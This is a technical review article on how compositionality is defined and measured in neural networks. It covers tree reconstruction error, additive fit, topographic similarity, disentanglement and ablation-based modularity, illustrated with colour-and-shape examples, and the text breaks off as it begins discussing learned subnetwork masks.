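# Measuring compositionality in neural networks: structured representations or modular computation

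## What in a neural network can be compositional?

A complex thing is compositional if its parts and their arrangement determine what the whole is or means. Philosophers and linguists first used the term for sentences. Someone who knows the words and the grammar can understand a sentence they have never heard before. Machine learning researchers now use the term for neural networks, but in different senses. Some use it to describe the patterns that arise inside a network when it processes an input, and others to describe how the network divides up its work. Many mean only that the network gives correct answers on unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts.

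A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, which scales the signal passing along it. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it and passes on a number, its activation, that depends on the sum. The units are usually arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and the last layer gives the output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the right answers for the training data. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

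A representation is the pattern of activations that an input produces at a given layer. It is compositional if a fixed rule can build the representation of a whole from the representations of its parts. Computation is how the weights transform those patterns. It is modular if the network performs different subtasks in different parts, which a researcher could disable separately. Behaviour is the relation between inputs and outputs, which anyone can observe without examining the network's internals.

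### The blue square

Suppose a network has to name the colour and shape of a figure in an image. Colour (red or blue) and shape (circle or square) are factors, meaning parts of the data that can change independently. The training images show red circles, red squares and blue circles. The blue square is a held-out combination, kept for the test, so the training data includes blue figures and squares but no blue squares.

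Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, state the condition formally. Let $\mathbf{G}$ be the factors that matter to the task, and let $P_{train}(\mathbf{G})$ and $P_{test}(\mathbf{G})$ be the probabilities with which their combinations occur in training and in testing. The support of a distribution is the set of combinations whose probability is above zero. A test of compositional generalisation requires the two supports to have nothing in common:

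$$\text{supp}[P_{train}(\mathbf{G})] \cap \text{supp}[P_{test}(\mathbf{G})] = \emptyset$$

The rules that turn factors into images and labels must also stay the same from training to test.

Disjoint sets are not enough, since a green triangle would satisfy the equation too. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) also requires $\mathcal{P}_{test} \subseteq \mathcal{P}_{train}$ and $\mathcal{R}_{test} \subseteq \mathcal{R}_{train}$, where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of primitive parts and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rules that combine them. Every part and every rule in the test must therefore have occurred in training. The condition on rules matters when the parts are operations rather than colours. For example, a network that has learned to carry out "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" can be tested on "jump twice and turn left",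 a new command made of familiar words and connectives. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) imposes a similar condition on factors and calls it compositional support. If the test contains a hue that was absent from training, the network must interpolate (if the hue lies between familiar ones) or extrapolate (if it lies beyond them), and a failure is little evidence about its ability to recombine.

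The training set here is {red circle, red square, blue circle} and the test set is {blue square}. The two sets do not overlap, but "blue" and "square" both occur in the training set. This is about the smallest case that meets the definition.

### From sentences to networks

Research on compositionality in neural networks builds on the older principle of compositionality. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) uses as its reference point, the meaning of a complex expression depends entirely on its structure and the meanings of its constituents. According to *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024), Rudolf Carnap explicitly formulated the principle and named it after his former teacher, the logician Gottlob Frege, who never explicitly formulated it himself, though philosophers often credit him with it. Carnap intended it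 for artificial languages. It became a hypothesis about speakers' minds only after Noam Chomsky's work on syntax in the 1950s and 1960s.

A language can have a compositional description without its speakers using one. Russin and colleagues illustrate this with a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans, which has ten names and ten predicates and therefore a hundred sentences. One speaker might know twenty word meanings and a rule for combining them, while another might have memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. The two would behave identically on those hundred sentences. To tell them apart, Evans proposed introducing a new name in one sentence and checking whether the speaker understood it with the other nine predicates, which is nearly the same as the test with the blue square.

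The principle can also apply to things other than words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of road signs, where a red circle with a diagonal bar contributes more or less the same meaning whether it lies over an arrow or a truck. We can ask whether signs, maps, thoughts or patterns of activation are compositional once we have defined what counts as a constituent.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used the principle of compositionality to argue against neural networks as theories of the mind. Their argument starts from systematicity, the observation that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English by memorizing an enormous phrase book might understand only one of these sentences, but real speakers don't have such gaps. This is what we would expect if the thoughts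 these sentences express consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, but it is hard to explain if each thought is a single unstructured item. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that mental representations have parts.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument needs two claims. First, complex representations contain simpler ones as constituents, and the content of the whole depends on the content of the constituents and how they are arranged. Second, mental processes are sensitive to that structure. For example, a process that gets from "P and Q" to "P" should work however complicated P and Q are. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) calls these two properties compositional representations and structure-sensitive operations. Fodor and Pylyshyn said explicitly that a system might have one without the other. A machine that stores structured expressions, but whose operation does not depend on their structure,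 lacks the second property.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also warned against two ways of finding structure where there is none, and both warnings still apply to anyone who measures networks. The first is to mistake the structure of a label for structure in the network. A researcher may label a unit "blue square", but no part of the unit stands for blue, and the unit would work the same way under any other label. The second is to assume that a pattern has constituents because it is spread over many units. A pattern over a hundred units has a hundred parts, but it has constituents only if some of those parts mean something themselves. Both cases are close to a conjunctive code, in which each combination gets its own pattern, unrelated to the patterns of its parts. With such a code, learning about blue circles and red squares does not help a network with blue squares.

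They required the constituents to be physically present in the whole, as the letter A is present in "A&B" on a page. The sum of two vectors (lists of numbers) fails this test because it contains neither vector as a separate piece, even though it depends on both in a fixed way. Later definitions relax the requirement. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) requires only that one can re-describe the representation as a simple function of symbol sequences with recombinable parts. The function must be simple because a big enough lookup table could connect any symbols to any patterns.

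Researchers still dispute whether neural networks have met the 1988 challenge. The cognitive scientists Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni proposed a training method that they say matches human systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) reply in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that this conclusion is premature.

Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote about compositionality in minds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large, broadly trained models, applied the term to engineering and distinguished several things it can describe. A model's architecture can be compositional, if its designers built it from modules. Its computation can be compositional, if subnetworks specialise in different operations, whether by design or through learning. Training and data can be compositional, for instance when engineers train several models on separate subsets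 of the data and then combine them. The learned representation can also be compositional. In the four-image example, the data are compositional because whoever drew the images chose colour and shape independently, but this doesn't establish whether the network is compositional.

The meaning of "computation" changed between 1988 and 2021. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked whether a process responds to the structure of what it operates on, whereas the survey describes a division of labour among subnetworks. Researchers now measure modular computation as this division of labour. A single undivided mechanism could still respond to structure, and a network with a division of labour could still use conjunctive codes throughout.

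Compositional representation also has a drawback. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* points out that "red" refers to different colours in "red wine" and "red onion", so a representation in which "red" makes the same contribution every time will get some wholes wrong. Fodor and Pylyshyn had made a similar allowance for idioms, since knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket". The example with two colours and two shapes avoids this problem, which is one reason to use it.

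### What right answers leave open

A network can name the blue square correctly without representing blue and square separately. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza et al., 2025) argues that researchers infer separate representations from this kind of success far too readily. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representations, but most of the benchmarks that cite them test behaviour. These benchmarks use behaviour as a proxy for a property that nobody can see directly, and it is good evidence only if the task cannot be done without that property. The paper distinguishes three cases.

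In the first case, the network behaves systematically on a test that does not really require it to. Suppose the network must choose among four names and gives the one it has never used to any image it does not recognise. It will label the blue square correctly, but it would also call a green triangle a blue square. Camposampiero and colleagues describe a less contrived version, which needs a third factor, such as size. A network might fuse size and shape into one code, treating "small square" as a single item. If only the small blue square is held out, the network can still succeed, because it has seen small red squares. If every small square is held out, it has no training examples of that item to draw on. Both tests measure compositional generalisation under the formal definition, but only the stricter one can reveal the fused code. This difference between tests cannot arise with two factors,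 because the blue square shares exactly one factor with each of its nearest neighbours in training.

In the second case the test is sound and the network passes it. Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that the network must have systematic representations. Vegner and colleagues regard the pass as evidence for anyone who already accepts Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory, but not as proof. Proof would take mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal parts produce its output. They add that a network which passed a sound test without systematic representations would be the counterexample needed to meet the 1988 challenge. Treating a pass as proof of such representations therefore assumes that no counterexample exists, which is the point in dispute.

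The third case, in which the network fails a sound test, is the hardest to interpret. The network may have no systematic representation, or it may have one but be unable to use it, much as a distracted child may fail to show an ability they have. Vegner and colleagues describe how the second can happen. If a component with suitable representations is followed by a non-systematic one, the whole system fails.

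A network can encode a blue square compositionally and still misidentify it. Suppose an early layer encodes colour in one set of units and shape in another, so that a blue square produces the pattern one would predict from its colour and shape. If the training data contain only red circles, red squares and blue circles, the later layers can fit them perfectly with the rule "if it is blue, say circle; if it is red, check the shape". A network that follows this rule will answer "blue circle" when it sees a blue square, although its own activations encode the correct shape. Someone who looked only at the answers would conclude that the network had never separated colour from shape, while someone who looked only at the early layer would expect it to answer correctly.

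Vegner and colleagues write about representations, but their argument also applies to modular computation. Four correct answers are equally compatible with separate subnetworks for colour and shape and with a single set of weights that handles both. Their third case is also in tension with their closing claim that representations drive generalisation, because the outcome in that case depends on how a later component uses a representation that was itself sound.

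Colour-and-shape tests measure only a weak form of systematic behaviour. Vegner and colleagues grade systematicity on a scale from the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley, who in 1994 distinguished weak, quasi- and strong systematicity. In the weak form, familiar words appear in new combinations but only in positions they have already occupied. The quasi-systematic form extends this to sentences embedded in other sentences, and the strong form requires words to work in positions that are new to them. Colour-and-shape tests have no embedding, and colour always fills the inside of a figure, never its outline, so a network could pass them and still fall far short of the systematicity Fodor and Pylyshyn meant.

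### Two questions about one network

Take the trained network, with its weights now fixed. A researcher who wants to know about its representations shows it images and records the activations at one layer. The question is whether the pattern for the blue square follows by a fixed rule from the way the layer encodes blue and the way it encodes square. If the rule is addition, changing red to blue should shift the activations by the same amount for squares as for circles. Writing $r$ for the representation, that means

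$$r(\text{blue square}) = r(\text{blue circle}) + r(\text{red square}) - r(\text{red circle})$$

Real networks will not be exactly compositional, so the researcher needs a score for how far they deviate, such as tree reconstruction error. The score applies only to the layer and the kind of composition rule tested, and another layer of the same network may give a different result.

Researchers can test for modularity by ablation, which means disabling part of the network and seeing which abilities it loses. If disabling part A stops the network from naming colours but not shapes, and disabling part B does the reverse, the result is a double dissociation, and the computation is modular with respect to colour and shape. This kind of division is sometimes called structural compositionality. The finding depends on which subtasks the researcher tests, because a network that keeps colour apart from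 shape might not keep size separate.

Structured representations and modular computation can each occur without the other, as two small constructions show. In the first, a hidden layer has four units, one for each combination of colour and shape, with one set of weights running to the colour names and another to the shape names. Cutting the first set leaves shape naming intact, so the computation is modular, although the code is purely conjunctive. This network fails on the blue square because no training image adjusted the weights leading out of the blue-square unit. In the second construction, blue and square score +1, and red and circle score −1. One hidden unit carries the colour score plus the shape score, and another carries the colour score minus the shape score. The two units feed four outputs, one for each full name. A positive value in the first unit favours "blue square" and a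 negative one "red circle", while the second unit decides in the same way between "blue circle" and "red square". This representation satisfies the equation above exactly, but no cut from that layer onwards impairs colour naming while sparing shape naming, or the reverse. Shutting off the first unit, for instance, leaves the network unable to tell either the colour or the shape of a blue square. Whether training ever produces networks like these is a question for experiment.

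## How is compositional structure in a representation measured?

Most researchers measure how compositional a layer is by listing the parts of each input, building the best compositional approximation of the layer's activations from those parts, and reporting the error.

### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, turned this idea into a general procedure called tree reconstruction error (TRE). It starts from a derivation for each input, a tree of the input's parts and the order in which they combine. The derivation of the blue square is ⟨blue, square⟩. A picture of two figures has a deeper one, such as ⟨⟨blue, square⟩, ⟨red, circle⟩⟩. The researcher must supply these trees, because TRE only tests whether a structure already known to be in the data reappears in the representation.

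Every indivisible part, or primitive, then gets a vector of its own, of the same length as the representations. Nobody can read these vectors off the network directly. It only ever processes whole figures, so it has no activation pattern for blue without a shape. The part vectors are therefore unknowns to solve for. A composition function, $*$, combines two vectors into one, and addition is the simplest choice. If $\eta_i$ is the vector of primitive $d_i$, two rules give the reconstruction $\hat{f}_\eta$ of any derivation:

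$$\hat{f}_\eta(d_i) = \eta_i, \qquad \hat{f}_\eta(\langle d, d' \rangle) = \hat{f}_\eta(d) * \hat{f}_\eta(d')$$

The researcher also chooses a distance $\delta$, which compares the reconstruction with the network's actual representation $f(x)$. An optimiser adjusts the part vectors until the total distance over all $n$ inputs is as small as possible. TRE is the average distance that remains:

$$\eta^* = \arg\min_\eta \sum_i \delta\big(f(x_i), \hat{f}_\eta(d_i)\big), \qquad \text{TRE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \delta\big(f(x_i), \hat{f}_{\eta^*}(d_i)\big)$$

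A lower TRE indicates a more compositional representation. TRE is zero on every input exactly when the representation of each whole equals the composition of the representations of its parts. Mathematicians call a map with this property a homomorphism, and a later score, homomorphism error, also measures departures from it.

For example, a layer might represent the four images from the previous section (red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square) as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), which we'll call the factor code. If blue is (1,0), square is (0,1), and red and circle are both (0,0), adding each image's color and shape vectors reproduces its representation exactly, so TRE is 0.

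In a conjunctive code, the layer has one unit per combination, so the patterns are (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,0,1). The best additive reconstruction of the blue square is (−1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 3/4), which is a Euclidean distance of 1/2 from the true pattern. The distance is the same for the other three images. No other part vectors give a smaller average distance. Additive reconstructions always satisfy the blue-square equation, but the true patterns violate it by a distance of 2, so the four reconstruction distances must sum to at least 2.

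### What Andreas measured

Andreas first used TRE to study a network during training. The information bottleneck theory divides learning into a phase in which errors fall and a later compression phase, in which representations lose information about the input. He wanted to know whether compression produces compositional representations. His network received two images of coloured digits that shared a concept, such as "green with heavy stroke", and had to decide whether a third image fitted it. He applied TRE to the vector in which the network summarised the concept, using addition as the composition function and cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

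Across ten training runs, TRE correlated with the mutual information between inputs and representations at r = 0.70, and at r = 0.71 in the second half of each run. Both quantities started low, rose, and then fell together. Andreas considers this consistent with the idea that compression finds compositional structure.

TRE started low because the untrained network's representations barely distinguished one input from another, and nearly identical vectors are easy to reconstruct from any parts. Some of the later fall in TRE could also be due to the representations becoming more alike. The network reached 75.2% accuracy on validation tasks, so its representations still held some information about the inputs, but the correlation alone doesn't show whether TRE fell because the structure improved or because information was lost.

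A second experiment compared TRE with human judgment. Andreas trained 100-dimensional vectors for words and two-word phrases on 250 million words of news text, and computed TRE for each phrase separately. People had rated noun compounds from 0 to 5 for how far their meaning follows from their words, with "gravy train" near the bottom and "graduate student" near the top. TRE tended to be lower for phrases people rated more compositional, with a rank correlation of −0.34. The phrases with the lowest TRE included "application form" and "polo shirt", and those with the highest included "lip service" and "nest egg". These extremes look right, but a correlation of this size leaves most of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

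### Additive fit and its baseline

When the composition function is addition and every input has one value for each of several factors, there is a quicker calculation. Subtract the mean activation vector from all representations. The vector for blue, $u_{\text{colour},\text{blue}}$, is then the average over all blue figures, and likewise for every other value. The additive fit $R^2$ is the share of the variance that sums of these vectors explain:

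$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c \big\| f(x_c) - \sum_i u_{i,c_i} \big\|^2}{\sum_c \big\| f(x_c) \big\|^2}$$

Here $c$ runs over the combinations, $c_i$ is the value of factor $i$ in combination $c$, and $f$ is the representation with the mean subtracted.

The factor code has an $R^2$ of 1. One would hope for a score near 0 from the conjunctive code, but it gets 2/3. Each squared residual is 1/4 and each pattern's squared distance from the mean is 3/4, so the additive model explains two thirds of the variance in a code with no additive structure to find. The reason is that four patterns vary in only three independent directions, and an additive model with two colours and two shapes can fit two of them whatever the patterns are. With $k$ values per factor there are $k^2-1$ directions, of which the model can fit $2(k-1)$, so a conjunctive code scores

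$$\frac{2(k-1)}{k^2-1} = \frac{2}{k+1}$$

The conjunctive score is about 0.18 for ten colours and ten shapes. A raw $R^2$ of 0.6 would be well above that score with ten values per factor, but below the conjunctive score with two.

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) measured three families of pretrained image models (CLIP, SigLIP and DINO) on datasets with known factors. They found $R^2$ between 0.4 and 0.6, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Each model beat the baseline on each dataset, but the two ranges overlap slightly, so a score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing which dataset it came from. Uselis et al. conclude that the representations are only partly additive.

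Before computing the score, they rescaled the activations so that a few dominant directions could not inflate the score. They also trained linear classifiers, called probes, to recognise each factor value, and kept only the directions the probes used, which removed information unrelated to the chosen factors.

This second step can hide a conjunctive code. Suppose we train probes for colour and shape on all four one-hot patterns. The colour probe gives one weight to both blue units and the opposite weight to both red ones, and the shape probe does the same for squares and circles. In the two directions these probes use, the conjunctive code looks the same as the factor code, and its $R^2$ rises from 2/3 to 1. If we leave the blue square out of training, its unit gets no weight, and the additive fit is no longer perfect. For their comparison with accuracy on new combinations, Uselis and colleagues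 trained the probes on 10% of the combinations, which reduces the problem.

A more direct safeguard is to predict patterns left out of the fit. The blue-square equation predicts the fourth pattern from the other three. For the factor code, the prediction is exactly right. For the conjunctive code, it is (−1,1,1,0), while the true pattern is (0,0,0,1). The error is 2, four times the residual of the fit, and the prediction is closer to the patterns for the red square and the blue circle than to the true one. The error shrinks with more values per factor, but it always exceeds the error from guessing the average of the remaining patterns, so the conjunctive code does not score as compositional on this test.

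Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, use this leave-one-out method on sentences, words and the users of a film-rating site. They remove one item, solve for the attribute vectors using the rest, and predict the removed item's vector by adding up the vectors for its attributes. They then measure the prediction's error and its cosine similarity to the true vector, and check whether the true vector is its nearest neighbour. For comparison, they repeat the procedure with the attributes shuffled across items. They found that additive structure became stronger over training. It also became stronger in deeper layers of a language model, but declined at the top layer.

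Comparing with a shuffled or untrained baseline still does not show that the network created the structure, because some of it may already be in the input. Xie, Morcos and colleagues (2022), in *COAT*, tested this on rendered scenes of simple solids. Scene B adds some objects to scene A, and scene D adds the same objects to scene C, so the vector $z_B - z_A + z_C$ should equal $z_D$. Their score divides the size of the error by the average error for a randomly chosen scene and subtracts the result from 1.

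Raw pixels, with no network, scored 75.47% even when the objects overlapped heavily, and 97.18% when they did not. Slot attention, a model designed to give each object a separate part of the representation, scored 48.55%. Its score rose to 77.07%, just above the 75.47% for raw pixels, after the researchers removed duplicate slots and used the model's decoder to remove slots that contributed nothing to the image.

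Xie and colleagues also point out that TRE gives a very good score to a collapsed representation, one that assigns the same vector to every input, because setting all part vectors to zero makes the reconstruction perfect. They therefore require the prediction to be closer to the correct scene than to near-copies in which, for example, one object has changed colour, so a representation that had lost colour would fail.

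### Comparing distances, or single dimensions

Topographic similarity dispenses with reconstruction. It is the correlation, over all pairs of inputs, between how different the inputs are and how different their representations are:

$$\rho = \text{corr}\big(d_X(x_i, x_j),\; d_Z(z_i, z_j)\big)$$

Topographic similarity is the correlation between the distances among inputs and the distances among the messages or representations that encode them. Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby introduced it in 2006 to study language evolution, and it became a standard measure for the codes that artificial agents invent as they learn to communicate. Researchers choose distance measures to suit the data. For example, *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020) uses cosine similarity for objects and edit distance for messages. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential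 Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) correlates the ranks of the distances instead of their raw values.

If the distance between two of the four images is the number of factors on which they differ, the factor code has a topographic similarity of 1. The conjunctive code has none, because its patterns are all equally far apart and a constant cannot correlate with anything. The measure does better than $R^2$ on this pair of codes, but it also depends on differences unrelated to composition. If the colour unit of the factor code takes the values 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1, the code is still perfectly additive, but the correlation falls to 0.50 because a change of colour now moves the pattern ten times as far as a change of shape.

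Andreas worked out how the measure relates to TRE. Suppose that every input has a TRE of at most $\epsilon$, that the part vectors lie within a distance of 1 of each other and of zero, and that distances between wholes never exceed the summed distances between their parts. Then

$$\delta\big(f(x), f(x')\big) \le \Delta(d, d') + 2\epsilon$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of edits that turn one derivation into the other. Inputs with similar derivations must therefore have similar representations. The converse does not follow. If the representation of a sum is its result, 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 have different derivations and the same representation, so a low TRE does not guarantee a high topographic similarity.

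Disentanglement scores examine single dimensions. One widely used score comes from Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams, who proposed it in 2018. They train a predictor for each factor and record how important each dimension is to it. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of dimension $i$'s importance that goes to factor $j$, and let there be $F$ factors. The score of a dimension is one minus an entropy:

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{F} P_{ij} \log_F P_{ij}$$

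A dimension that helps to predict only one factor scores 1, and a dimension that helps equally to predict all factors scores 0. The overall score is the average of the dimensions' scores, weighted by each dimension's total importance.

A perfectly disentangled representation is also additive, since each dimension depends on only one factor, but an additive representation need not be disentangled. The two-unit layer at the end of the previous section, which carried the sum and the difference of the colour and shape scores, is the factor code after a rotation and a change of scale. Each unit is equally informative about both factors, so the disentanglement score drops from 1 to 0, although the blue-square equation still holds exactly. The conjunctive code also scores 0, because each of its units is as informative about colour as about shape, so the score cannot distinguish a rotated compositional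 code from a conjunctive one. Xie and colleagues confirmed that their measure avoids this problem, since it gave a perfect score both to a list of object attributes and to a random invertible mixture of the same list.

The table compares five codes for the four images, using addition, Euclidean distance and, for topographic similarity, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation.

| Code | TRE | $R^2$ | Topographic similarity | Disentanglement | Miss on the fourth pattern |
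|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor code | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Factor code, rotated | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Factor code, colour stretched tenfold | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Conjunctive code | 1/2 | 2/3 | undefined | 0 | 2 |
| Collapsed code (all zeros) | 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined | 0 |

### A definition that names no parts

For all these scores the researcher must list the parts in advance. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* proposes a way round this. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. Let $Z$ be a table of activations with one row per input. The theory considers programs that produce $Z$ in a particular way. Such a program first describes each row by a short string of symbols, $W$, then turns the strings into vectors with a function $f$, and finally corrects the remaining errors.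 The compositionality of $Z$ is

$$C(Z) = \frac{K(Z)}{K(Z \mid W)} = \frac{K(p_w) + K(W \mid p_w) + K(f) + K(Z \mid W, f)}{K(f) + K(Z \mid W, f)}$$

where $p_w$ is the probability distribution that the program uses to encode the strings efficiently. The numerator is the full length of the description, and the denominator is what remains once someone has supplied the strings. The ratio is high if the representation is rich but a short function rebuilds it accurately from its symbols. A collapsed representation scores low, because it takes hardly anything to describe in the first place.

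The search for the shortest program also finds the symbols, so nobody has to decide beforehand that the parts are colour and shape. The function $f$ is long if it needs a separate entry for every combination. With ten colours and ten shapes, a conjunctive code needs a table of 100 vectors, whereas an additive code needs 20 vectors and an instruction to add them. With two colours and two shapes, as in the running example, both codes need four vectors, so the additive code saves almost nothing. This kind of measurement therefore needs data in which the combinations far outnumber the parts.

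Under the theory, a modular $f$, built from a few reusable pieces, also makes a representation more compositional, because the program has to define each piece only once. A modular $f$ does not imply a modular network, because $f$ is part of the shortest description of the activations, and the weights that produced them may be organised quite differently.

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, in general. The length of any program that reproduces the data is an upper bound on $K$, but a shorter program may exist. The estimate of $C(Z)$ is a ratio of two such upper bounds, so it could err in either direction. The researchers calculated $C(Z)$ only for synthetic representations, where they knew the generating program.

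$C(Z)$ and topographic similarity often gave conflicting results in these cases. Dividing a representation of fixed size among more symbols raised $C(Z)$, as one would expect if more of the content comes from combining parts, but lowered topographic similarity.

For learned representations they used an easier version, $C^L(Z)$, in which the symbols are given. They estimated the denominator by training a model on the data one item at a time and adding up its prediction errors. A simple mapping from symbols to vectors is quick to learn, so it gives a smaller total. Agents that invented a code in a communication game scored 1, the lowest possible value, meaning that the mapping between messages and objects was arbitrary. Agents whose training included periodic resets, with each generation learning from the last, scored higher.

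A comparison of English, French, German, Spanish and Japanese found them about equally compositional, but the researchers had to assume that all five are equally expressive, and they used sentence vectors from a pretrained model as a proxy for meanings. The easier version also loses the theory's main advantage, because someone again has to supply the symbols.

### Does the score describe the data or the network?

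In the phrase experiment, Andreas kept the model fixed and compared phrases. "Nest egg" had a high TRE because, in English, the phrase means more than its words. In the digit experiment, the tasks stayed the same while the network changed, so changes in TRE had to come from the network. Without such a comparison, a single TRE value can't be attributed to either the data or the network.

*Recursive Neural Networks with Bottlenecks Diagnose (Non-)Compositionality* (Dankers and Titov, 2023) introduces a score for the compositionality of data. It uses Tree-LSTMs, networks that follow an expression's syntax tree and compute each node's vector from the vectors of its children. The computation can still be non-compositional, because a node's vector may carry details of the words below it that are interpreted only at the top of the tree. Dankers and Titov therefore train another network with a bottleneck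 that limits how much information passes up the tree, either by adding noise and penalising information, by randomly switching units off during training, or by using fewer units. An input's score is the distance between its representations in the two networks. If each subexpression has a meaning of its own, the network can pass that meaning upwards and discard the rest, so the bottleneck should have little effect.

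They tested this on arithmetic with planted exceptions. In 12% of the training expressions, a zero in the right half of the tree took on the value of the leftmost number in the expression. The unrestricted network got close to the correct answers even on these, which it could do only by passing the leftmost number up the tree. A tree-shaped architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that a network composes meanings step by step. The bottleneck worsened predictions far more for the exceptions than for ordinary expressions, and ranking the expressions by distance put the exceptions towards the end. Because the researchers had planted the exceptions, they could check that the score had found a property of the data.

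There is no such check for film reviews, where the ranking placed sarcastic sentences, and sentences that reverse the sentiment of their parts, towards the non-compositional end. When Dankers and Titov put the least compositional sentences in the test set instead of the most compositional ones, accuracy fell from 50.5% to 39.4% for an LSTM, an older type of language network, and from 54.6% to 51.6% for RoBERTa, a larger pretrained model. The ranking therefore picks out sentences that are hard for other networks too. But Dankers and Titov acknowledge that it depends on the syntax trees, so a sentence may look non-compositional only because its tree is poor.

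The coloured shapes are easier to interpret because they are compositional by construction. If a layer has a large residual on this data, the cause is either the network or the researcher's choice of parts and rule.

### The choice of parts and rule

The main objection to these scores is that the choice of parts can determine the result. The factor code has a TRE of 0 when the parts are colour and shape. But the same images can also be identified uniquely by their colour and whether they belong to the pair {red circle, blue square}. With these parts, the best additive reconstruction misses every pattern by 1/2, the same error as for the conjunctive code earlier, and $R^2$ is only 1/2.

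The composition rule matters as much. If we multiply the vectors unit by unit instead of adding them, blue can be (0,0,1,1) and square (0,1,0,1). Their product is (0,0,0,1), the conjunctive code's pattern for the blue square, and suitable vectors for red and circle give the other three patterns. The conjunctive code then has a TRE of 0. Andreas proves that whenever every input has its own derivation, some composition function brings TRE to zero, since it can list the right output for each pair. He concludes that the researcher has to commit to a restricted set of functions beforehand.

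Choosing too simple a composition rule makes a measure miss compositional structure that is present. *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi, 2020) distinguishes phrases like "blue circle", which just means the overlap of blue things and circles, from phrases like "biggest apple", whose parts interact in a more complex way. Most of the measures reviewed in the paper counted the second kind of structure as a failure of compositionality. TRE was the exception, because its composition function is adjustable.

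TRE scores depend on which parts the researcher chooses, but that does not make them arbitrary. A TRE value measures how closely a layer fits a specific structure, such as being additive in colour and shape, and two researchers who test the same layer for the same structure will get the same value. The task often determines which parts to test. A network that must name colours and shapes has to distinguish them, but it does not have to report whether a figure belongs to the pair {red circle, blue square}.

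One way to choose the rule for combining parts is to consider what later layers can use. Uselis and colleagues consider only linear readouts, because a powerful enough readout could make any representation that keeps its inputs distinct look compositional by memorising it. An ordinary layer begins by taking weighted sums, so it can use additive structure most directly.

Testing on held-out combinations also reveals when a rule fits only because it is flexible. After fitting to the red circle, red square and blue circle, addition makes a definite prediction for the blue square. That prediction is right for the factor code and badly wrong for the conjunctive code. Multiplication makes no definite prediction for either code. In the conjunctive code, the blue-square unit is zero in all three training patterns, and part vectors that make it 0, 1 or 50 for the blue square fit those patterns equally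 well. Multiplication's perfect TRE therefore came from including the blue square in the fit. Passing this test does not establish that a representation leads to correct answers on new combinations.

A poor score remains hard to interpret because the representation may have a kind of structure that the researcher did not test for. The complexity-based definition would in principle detect that structure, but in practice its estimates depend on the compression method. Researchers can also try other composition rules, but the more they try, the more likely one is to fit by chance, and the more held-out combinations they need to rule that out.

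## How is modularity of computation measured?

Two networks can compute differently with the same representation. Suppose both receive the factor code, in which $c$ gives the colour (0 for red, 1 for blue) and $s$ gives the shape (0 for circle, 1 for square), and both must name the colour and the shape. The factor-unit network has two hidden units. One copies $c$ and feeds only the colour names, and the other copies $s$ and feeds only the shape names. The combination-unit network has four hidden units, one for each combination of colour and shape. Its blue-square unit, for instance, computes $\max(0, c+s-1)$, which is 1 for a blue square and 0 for anything else. Each of the four units feeds one colour name and one shape name. Both networks always answer correctly, and any score computed on their shared input layer is the same for both.

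We can measure modularity by disabling units and checking which accuracies fall. Setting the factor-unit network's colour unit to zero makes it label every figure red, so colour accuracy drops to 50% while shape accuracy stays at 100%. Setting the shape unit to zero does the reverse, and the two results together form a double dissociation. If we disable the combination-unit network's blue-square unit, the network has no signal left for blue squares and can only guess. Blue squares make up a quarter of the images and it guesses right half the time, so colour and shape accuracy both fall to 87.5%. Disabling more of its units lowers both accuracies further, always by the same amount as each other.

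The result also depends on what we disable. If we cut only the combination-unit network's connections to the colour names, it can no longer name colours but can still name shapes, so this network is modular in its weights but not in its units. Anyone testing a trained network for modules therefore has to decide whether to look for sets of weights, groups of units, or directions in activation space.

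### Finding a subnetwork with a mask

In a trained network, nobody knows beforehand which of the millions of weights belong together. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) used learned masks to search for these sets of weights, as Róbert Csordás and colleagues had done in an earlier study. The paper tested whether networks develop structural compositionality, meaning that each subtask has its own subnetwork that can be removed separately.

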